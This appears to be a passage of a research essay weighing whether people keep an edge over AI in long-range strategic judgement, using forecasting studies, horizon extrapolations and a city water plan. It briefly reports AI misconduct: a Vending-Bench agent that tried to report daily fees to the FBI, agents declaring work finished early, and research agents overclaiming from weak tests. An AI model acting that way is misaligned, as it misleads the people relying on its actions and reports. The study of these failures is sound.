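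Peng and colleagues propose the residual, but the measurements they cite are only data from which one could be calculated. In ChainSWE, a set of 100 chains of software bugs, AI systems fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, systems scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but at most 38% when they did them in one continuous run.

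These gaps are large, but they are not residuals, because the ChainSWE average includes bugs that came after a failed repair. The residual compares success at each stage only after the earlier stages have gone well. The results show that much of the difficulty comes from inheriting flawed work. A person could help by correcting the code between repairs, but an automatic test that sends the AI back to try again could also help.

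### Months of software work

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports how far such tests can take current AI on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then ran the AI in his own harness with almost no supervision. It completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work. One of the programs rivalled a large commercial product in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked some features.

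Greenblatt estimated that on tasks like these, which are easy to verify and need few new ideas, publicly available AI had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite and thought it plausible that the factor was well over 100. He had expected a factor of four. Twenty times the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

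He attributes this to how easily the work can be checked, which lets developers train the AI on such tasks and lets the AI find its own mistakes as it works. It can write a set of tests, see which ones fail, fix the failures and repeat until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Nearly all of this is one person's judgement, and nobody else can assess the results because he did not reveal what the two projects were.

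Greenblatt also saw the AI write poor code, set bad priorities and tend to declare itself finished too early. On a research task that required improving something already well optimised, it made only about a week's progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks AI's judgement in such matters is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He expected that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a great deal, since the AI often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

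He also expected that by the end of 2026 the 90% horizon on these tasks would be hours or days, while the 50% horizon would be years or decades. A commenter on the post noted that if every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the 90% horizon would be only about 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The commenter suggested that some of the tasks contain a part that needs taste or a new idea, and that the AI fails whenever it reaches one. Greenblatt agreed that some tasks contain a part that is hard for AI. If so, whether a project contains such a part matters more than its length, and someone has to recognise that part to know when the AI needs help.

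### How much time each worker needs

Another commenter doubted that these results show such a long horizon. When an AI can use a lot of computing, the commenter argued, a better measure is the smallest *T* for which an unlimited supply of people could do the task if each worked on it for only *T* hours. Suppose the task is to copy an existing program that comes with a full set of tests. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original program behaves, make the test pass and hand over to the next person. The job might take one person a year, but *T* might be only a few days or a week.

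The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to write code hard to maintain. The AI's work looked roughly like that. On this view, AI does well on huge software tasks mainly because they are easy to divide, and it would do worse on tasks that a succession of newcomers couldn't do.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and found it plausible that AI's horizon on this measure was a few days or so. But his own estimates limited the AI's spending on computing to about what the human work would cost, so he suggested capping the team's total labour at about 100 times what the task normally needs. He also pointed out that even a short horizon on this measure may matter, because an AI that could match a team of people who each work for one week might speed up AI research considerably. He added that AI may become unusually good at divided work, because it reads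 notes quickly and can learn to write good ones for the next copy of itself.

The commenter accepted that short horizons could have large effects, but thought AI would then be strongest on work that is easy to split, and that people would stay closely involved for longer. This supports a version of the human advantage. In the water plan, *T* would be small for the rainfall records and the leakage tests, but probably large for deciding what the plan should cover, because whoever decides has to understand how everything else fits together.

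### Length or checkability

A task's length alone is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Opus 4.6 failed half the time at METR's 12-hour tasks, while AI of about the same generation made months of progress on Greenblatt's projects. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, so having a test at the end can't by itself explain the difference. Greenblatt thinks the larger gap is between tasks an AI can check for itself as it works and tasks only its developers can check. His projects were also well specified and easy to improve bit by bit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But the results from the harness and the chains of bugs also suggest that AI can join short tasks when it has a reliable way to check whether each one succeeded.

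Without such a test, a task's length matters again, because errors accumulate and nobody knows which stage to repeat. Work can also pass a test and still be poor, like the code in Greenblatt's projects.

The tasks AI can do unaided are therefore largely the same ones the council can check. AI could already do much of the work on the seven pieces of the water question that people can at least partly check, and could increasingly organise that work itself. The council would contribute most on the four forecasts, the acceptable risk of a shortage and the choice of pieces. The acceptable risk is for the council to decide, but people have an advantage on the forecasts and the choice of pieces only if they judge such questions better than AI does.

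## How well people and AI judge long-range questions

People and AI may both be unable to answer some long-range questions. A forecaster's knowledge of the present always contains small errors, and if these grow quickly enough, no amount of intelligence will produce a useful forecast past a certain date.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. A forecast then stays useful for a time

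*T* = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

Here δ is the error in the starting information, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, much better information extends the forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely adds about 20 days. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks and estimates that cutting the starting errors tenfold would add up to five days.

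The same formula allows much longer forecasts where errors grow slowly.

| Time for errors to double | Gain from information 10 times better | Gain from information 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6.6 days | 20 days |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 5 years | 17 years | 50 years |

Suppose the council knows the present demand for water to within 1%, can tolerate an error of 16%, and its forecast errors double every five years. Its forecast is useful for four doublings, or 20 years. To cover the 38 years of the desalination plan, it would have to know present demand to within 0.08%. But these errors may not grow exponentially. If they grew in proportion to time, halving their growth rate would double the useful range.

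Chaos also limits forecasts of particular events more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given day in 2050, but a climate model can estimate how often dry years will occur, which is closer to what the council needs.

Barak and Edelman argue that because the world is unpredictable, greater intelligence adds little to long-range forecasts. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one at short range. But its error grows as it forecasts further ahead, until the model does no better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. Beyond that point, extra skill doesn't help. They think macroeconomic forecasting works similarly. They claim that small differences in starting conditions matter a great deal in societies, but not that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system.

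They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both the questions that simple rules can answer and the ones that nobody can, and concentrate on those in between. On this view, AI's advantage should be largest on the middle questions. The inference depends on where that middle range ends, which the formula can't determine without a measured rate of error growth. Better foresight might extend how far ahead people can forecast by a few days in one field and by decades in another.

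Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. A warning of a water shortage may lead residents to use less, and a council that promises to build 10,000 homes can make its own population forecast come true. People can also correct a plan as they go. A council that reviews its water prices every year needs to forecast only about a year ahead to set them. A better strategist could therefore do well by responding to events and influencing them, even in a world too unpredictable for elaborate plans. This approach helps less with a desalination plant, because the council can't undo the decision once it has spent the money.

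A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This is a fair point about a contest with a hostile AI, but it matters less for advice, where the council cares how good the AI's recommendations usually are.

If nobody can foresee the demand for water in 2050, people are neither better nor worse than AI at predicting it. The council would then do better to choose a plan that works tolerably well across a wide range of demand.

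### The cognitive scores of Swedish chief executives

Barak and Edelman looked for the same pattern among people. They used figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on how men who later entered various occupations had scored on cognitive ability in the Swedish army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
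| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Executives and politicians make longer-horizon decisions and earn more than doctors or lawyers, but they scored lower. Barak and Edelman argued that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would score in the top 0.1%. The average head of a large company scored higher than only about 80% of men.

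Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. Cognitive ability has many forms that are only modestly correlated, experience matters a great deal, and boards don't always hire the people who would perform best. In his view, the data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence helps with long-term planning.

A calculation supports him. Suppose boards reliably hire people who are three standard deviations above the mean in leadership, and leadership correlates at 0.3 with the test score. The people they hire would average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the test, close to the figure for large companies. Now suppose the correlation is 0.5, so cognitive ability matters considerably more, but boards are imperfect judges whose rankings correlate at 0.6 with true leadership. The people they rank three standard deviations above the mean would again average 0.9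 on the test, so the Swedish averages fit both cases.

The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, while pay nearly triples. Christiano took chief executives' high pay and above-average scores as some evidence that ability does affect how well a company performs. Barak and Edelman conceded that companies might in theory do better with cleverer executives, but found this implausible given how much companies already pay for the job.

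Another objection is that the people in the table may differ only slightly in planning ability compared with what is possible. Luck and experience could then outweigh the differences among them, while a far more capable AI system could still have a large advantage. Barak accepted that he could not rule this out, but he saw no evidence for it and expected no sudden change in kind above the human range.

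### How accurate people are over years and decades

Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. Most of the forecasts were for one to ten years ahead.

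As a group, the experts were about as accurate as random guessing, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from recent trends. Specialists did hardly better than well-read people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The one-theory experts did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality.

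Tetlock later found people who forecast much better. In tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues identified the most accurate participants, whom they called *superforecasters*. But most of those questions had answers within a year, so the results are only weak evidence about forecasts of ten or thirty years.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely certain rare changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which countries' borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where expertise had given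 no advantage even at short range.

One possible reason for the difference is that a country needs years of visible preparation to build a bomb, whereas a state can break up within months. The council's population forecast is like the nuclear question in that some of the evidence is already visible. Everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 has already been born, but migration in and out of a single city is harder to foresee.

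So people can have some foresight over 25 years in some subjects. Tetlock's results are much less encouraging for the general claim that people judge long-range questions well. They also suggest a simple check the council could make before trusting its own planners over an AI, which is whether the planners' past forecasts were more accurate than extending a straight line through past demand. An AI can draw that line in seconds.

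### AI in forecasting contests

The most direct comparisons of people and AI use questions about future events, so neither can look up the answer. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) averaged the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions from a three-month tournament. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between this average and the forecast of a crowd of 925 people.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a test that continually adds new questions. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters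 and 0.101 for the best AI, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Some ForecastBench questions ask about events up to ten years away. Nobody can score those yet, so the published results cover only forecasts whose outcomes became known between a week and about a year later.

AI has since beaten people in at least one open contest, the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on current affairs whose questions have answers within a few months. An AI from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI won in 2026. A single tournament has only dozens of questions, so luck plays a large part. The scoring also rewards keeping forecasts up to date, and an AI can revise every forecast daily, which few hobbyists have time to do. Still, the clear lead people had in 2024 on questions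 weeks or months ahead had shrunk or disappeared by 2026.

This only partly fits premise 1, that AI's lead over people shrinks on longer tasks. AI has caught up where feedback is fairly quick, as the premise would suggest. No one knows yet whether people are still ahead at ten or thirty years, because it is too early to check AI's forecasts at that range.

### AI-run businesses and AI business advice

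Running a business combines forecasting with action. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI models a simulated vending machine and $500. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, while the only person tested, who had five hours, ended with $844. But every model sometimes failed badly. In one run, the AI decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

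A second version simulates a full year. Models had improved a great deal by early 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still finishing with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Feedback is quick in both versions because customers respond to a new price the next simulated day, and a whole simulated year takes hours or days of real time.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money in Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes that it sold below cost. It also ignored a customer who offered $100 for drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop made a profit most weeks. The developers added an AI chief executive to discipline the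 shopkeeper, but it approved most requests for lenient treatment and helped little. Better procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting, helped more. The shop's decisions produced feedback within days or weeks and didn't require a view of the next decade.

Studies of strategic advice are closer to the council's problem. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI mentor based on GPT-4 and gave the others an ordinary business guide. Over five months, the mentor made no difference on average. It improved performance by just over 15% for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well and reduced it by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

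Successful and struggling owners asked for advice equally readily, but the struggling owners asked about much harder problems. This is consistent with the AI giving good advice on narrow questions and poor advice on broad ones. It could also mean successful owners were better at telling good advice from bad, which is the skill the council needs. Either way, the model dates from 2023, and five months is a short time to judge a strategy.

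Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that language models could write and evaluate business plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The researchers relied mostly on other people's opinions of the plans, so they got feedback quickly instead of waiting for the businesses to succeed or fail.

### Research judgement

Researchers have tested AI's judgement most thoroughly in their own field. Someone running a research project has to choose a direction, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognise when an approach has failed.

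Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

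They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed too much for a model that works on tables. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run it, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every fault they met. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

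The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

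The agents also received regular reviews from other AI systems. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found most serious. But it mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Premise 4 is that people can choose the right pieces and combine the answers well. The agents had most of the right pieces but failed to combine them well.

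Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to test whether the software around the model had caused the failures. The new agent found a better set of real data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in the same kinds of ways.

The evidence is still limited to two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Six days is much less time than the human authors took, although the Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

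Experts' judgement of research is inconsistent too. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. The graders in the shadow evaluations knew their subjects far better than an average reviewer, but they judged the work soon after it was finished, and it can take years to learn whether research mattered.

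Felin and Holweg (2024) offer a theoretical reason why people might be better at such work. They argue that people can hold a belief that goes beyond the existing data, reason about what would cause it to be true, and run experiments that produce the missing data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. The pioneers of flight persisted, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. But many people have also persisted with wrong ideas, and AI agents now run their own experiments. The theory explains how people could be right about something the existing data don't support, but not how often they are.

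### What AI companies report about their own research

AI does far better when a research question comes with a score to improve, which the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, guided by the results of each one, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

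In everyday work at OpenAI, agents often needed guidance on shorter tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the company's research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small share of the text its agents produced.

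These figures are weaker evidence of human judgement than they seem. A person might intervene to correct a bad plan or to supply a missing password. A plan is also much shorter than the code that carries it out, so planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it. And people setting the priorities doesn't mean they do it better than AI would.

Anthropic tried to compare people and AI directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April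 2026.

The company chose moments when the human had made a poor choice, so 64% doesn't mean that the model's judgement is better than a researcher's. Even against these poor choices, Opus 4.5 was only about even. The rise of 13 points is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. However, with 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Feedback also came within a working session, and choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what a laboratory should study for the next five years.

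Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The measure rates AI's role in the company's AI research and development from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where AI works entirely by itself. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached level 5.

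"Leads" here means that the AI leads in carrying out a task, while a person still decides what to ask for. Only level 5 would require an AI to identify the problem and determine what work is needed to solve it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore shows strong growth in AI's ability to work from vague instructions, but it is little evidence of whether AI can choose what is worth doing.

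Claude also produced the ratings, using internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Globaia reports that METR itself thinks its November investigation of Anthropic requires the public to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

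Anthropic thinks humans have a comparative advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes choosing problems and recognising dead ends. It also suggests that AI may lack taste only for a time, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes. The evidence so far fits this better than a permanent barrier. Agents failed badly at judgement in the summer of 2026, but the one measure that covers several models has been rising.

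### Gooen's case for trusting AI on strategy

Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and builds forecasting software, thinks AI can earn trust on the questions that the argument reserves for people. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he imagines systems that answer questions such as which public companies should replace their chief executives, or how a government should divide its resources. He expects that developers will be able to build them with existing methods.

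He argues in part that AI faces weak human competition. The commentators he most respects rely on public information and careful analysis, both of which AI can use. He claims that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, and thinks boards probably chose them for many other skills. If so, chief executives' cognitive scores are a poor guide to what strategy requires, and AI could outperform many leaders at strategy without being extraordinary.

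Gooen also disputes that AI can improve only at what people can easily verify. AI has become better at writing simple, well-documented code, although no test measures those qualities precisely. For strategy, he suggests several ways to test an AI:

- Ask it to predict what a particular expert would conclude after long thought.
- Have it play complex strategy games such as Civilization.
- Score its forecasts.
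- Check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors.
- Compare its answers with those of larger models, or of the same model with more time to think.
- Require a detailed justification for any surprising claim.

Each of these replaces a slow test with a faster one that leaves something out. An AI that perfectly predicts an expert will repeat the expert's mistakes, and Tetlock's experts made many. A game reveals the winner within hours, but its rules are fixed. A good plan must be consistent, but a consistent plan can rest on a false forecast. In the discussion of his post, Gooen suggested recording an AI's strategic advice now and having the most trusted AI available in ten years grade it, which would produce better grades but take a decade.

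When a reader objected that strategic ability is hard to test, Gooen agreed, but said people should be equally suspicious of human strategists. He expects most prominent people would refuse to be tested. An AI can't refuse, and it can answer thousands of questions under identical conditions. This gives AI an advantage in earning trust, separate from how good its judgement is.

He doesn't expect the change to be sudden or especially lucrative. Bad decisions often result from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and usually someone has already recommended the right course. He guesses that improving an organisation's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. Trust would grow gradually, as it has with driver-assistance systems, while people learn which questions an AI handles well.

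It is hard to establish whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no forecasts and human planners are right on 65%. A test would need about 1,400 independent questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Such a test is feasible within a year if the questions resolve within three months, but with thirty-year questions it would not finish until the 2050s.

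The council could first test the AI and its planners on shorter versions of its question, asking them to forecast next year's water demand in several hundred cities and repeating this each year before it commits to the plant. Whichever was clearly more accurate at one year might not be at thirty, but Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy lasted longer on topics where expertise already helped at short range. If neither could beat a simple trend line even a year ahead, the council would have little reason to rely on either one's forecast for 2050.

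## How long the human advantage could last

If people are still better than AI at questions that won't be answered for ten or thirty years, premise 5 requires their lead to last long enough to matter. How long is enough depends on which decisions the council wants human judgement for. The council needs good human judgement this year to decide on the contract, but it will need good judgement until 2064 to set prices, plan repairs and decide whether to expand the plant.

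### From sixteen hours to ten years

If the task horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, it reaches a target after

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. The table starts from 1 April 2026 and uses three doubling times: METR's fastest estimate, the four months given by several later estimates, and METR's original seven months.

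| Target | Doublings | 89 days | Four months | Seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | December 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | October 2028 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

The starting point affects the dates less than the pace does. At the four-month pace, starting from the bottom of the model's plausible range (8.5 hours) delays every date by about four months, and starting from the top (55 hours) brings every date forward by about seven months.

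Now suppose that AI is 32 times worse at messy strategic work than at METR's tasks, so that its horizon there is only 30 minutes. Since 32 is two multiplied by itself five times, AI needs five more doublings, which take 20 months at the four-month pace. Asking for 80% reliability costs about two more, because the model's 80% horizon is roughly 4 hours. These are the dates for a working year:

| Assumption | 89 days | Four months | Seven months |
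|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | December 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 80% success | June 2028 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 50% success, 32 times worse | March 2029 | March 2030 | March 2033 |
| 80% success, 32 times worse | August 2029 | November 2030 | May 2034 |

A large handicap delays AI only briefly because each doubling of AI's time horizon halves what is left of the handicap. At one doubling every four months, a thousandfold handicap lasts 40 months and a millionfold one lasts less than seven years. On METR's tasks, AI's horizon grew about 24-fold in about sixteen months, from 40 minutes with o1 to 16 hours with Mythos Preview. That is nearly the five doublings needed to make up a 32-fold handicap.

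A handicap of 32 is close to what Naam found when he compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with real work at OpenAI and Google. He accepts that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, but he disputes the pace because he finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, AI is improving more slowly at real work than at test tasks, so no fixed number of extra doublings describes the difference.

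Slower improvement would change the dates far more than a low starting point does. If strategic judgement started at 30 minutes and doubled only every twenty months, as METR found for self-driving cars, it would reach a working year in 2046 rather than 2030. Estimating how long the human advantage will last therefore requires measuring how fast AI's judgement is improving, not only how bad it is today.

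### Will the pace hold?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI quickly learns to improve itself. The forecast allowed for three kinds of growth. The doubling time could stay the same, shrink by 10% with each doubling, or grow by 10% with each doubling. Lifland gave the first two a 45% chance each and the third a 10% chance.

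They suggest that growth might speed up because people seem to find it easier to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can organise a month's work already has most of the skills needed for two months. They are unsure whether this applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

If the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months, their three cases give very different estimates of when it would reach a working year.

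| Each doubling takes | No handicap | 32 times worse | Time the handicap buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | December 2027 | August 2028 | 8 months |
| The same time | July 2028 | March 2030 | 20 months |
| 10% more time than the last | May 2029 | May 2033 | 47 months |

In the accelerating case, all the doublings take no more than 40 months in total, however many there are. The horizon would become infinite in August 2029, and no handicap could delay the date past then. Real growth can't follow this formula to the end, but the formula shows how much the delay from a handicap depends on the shape of the curve.

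Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to expect this is that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing. Once it uses a large part, they can't multiply it by ten again without multiplying their whole budget. If the doubling time went from four months back to seven at the start of 2027, AI would reach a working year in about October 2029, some fourteen months later than if it had stayed at four. With the 32-fold handicap, it would take until about September 2032.

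The case for acceleration rests largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better successor.)

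Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be to explain the extra progress. An AI's abilities depend on how much computing goes into its training and how efficiently the training uses it. If all the extra progress comes from efficiency, efficiency must be growing about two to three times as fast as before. But finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour is roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

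This estimate depends heavily on how much extra labour speeds up discovery. If the speed of discovery rose only with the cube root of labour, a 2.5-fold speed-up would require about 16 times the labour instead of about six times. Cotra calls her number very uncertain, but she thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. But Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, and readers can't settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence. The measured speed-up also comes from scores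 on well-specified tests, so it is strongest as evidence about the work AI already does best.

### Is strategic judgement on this curve?

The projection assumes that AI's judgement when feedback is slow will improve as fast as its programming. One reason to doubt this, as Newsroom America notes, is that reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress in programming, is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, was not surprised that models did badly on METR's more open-ended tasks in November.

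Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how much time the lack of feedback would add. They imagined an AI that can complete month-long software projects when it has clear instructions and tests, and asked how much longer AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, to do the same with only a vague description and no tests. Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months and Lifland's was 6. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months, with an upper bound of nearly five years, and considered this the largest remaining obstacle.

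Even the longest of these estimates is for work that someone could assess soon after the AI finished it, not for a plan whose results take thirty years to arrive. The estimates also rest on thin evidence, mainly how much AI's scores on RE-Bench fall when it can't make several attempts and keep the best.

Doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI with a strategic horizon of 30 minutes would have only harder doublings ahead.

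Foresight may improve along a different curve. If errors grow as they do in a chaotic system, how far ahead anyone can see grows only linearly, even when information improves exponentially. The working year in the table would then be a poor threshold for the end of the human advantage, because AI only has to answer the council's question better than people do, and the experts Tetlock studied were not very accurate forecasters.

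### What a 50% success rate is worth

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% horizons does not address reliability at all. He points out that Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% standard, and that plenty of room would be left at 80% or 95%.

How much an AI's reliability matters depends on whether anyone can check its results. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent, and a test reliably recognises success. Four attempts then produce at least one good result 94% of the time, so a 50% success rate is very useful for repairing software. A council that gets four different thirty-year plans and cannot tell which are sound gains much less. High reliability therefore matters most on the big-picture questions where humans are supposed to have the advantage.

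On METR's curve for Mythos Preview, the horizon at 95% reliability is about 50 minutes. Raising it to 16 hours would take 4.2 doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every four months. Reaching 16 hours at 99% reliability would take about two years if the risk of failure is constant during a task, and almost three and a half years if the risk falls as steeply as Hamilton estimated. People do not reach 99% reliability on strategic questions, so an AI could overtake them long before it reached 99% itself.

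### Forecasts for different milestones

Published forecasts of when AI will overtake people differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the first *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their definition includes running experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities, so a short-horizon AI could meet it.

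The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, used a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those occupations would include city planners and chief executives, so the date when AI meets the definition depends on the last occupation in which people remain ahead.

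| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
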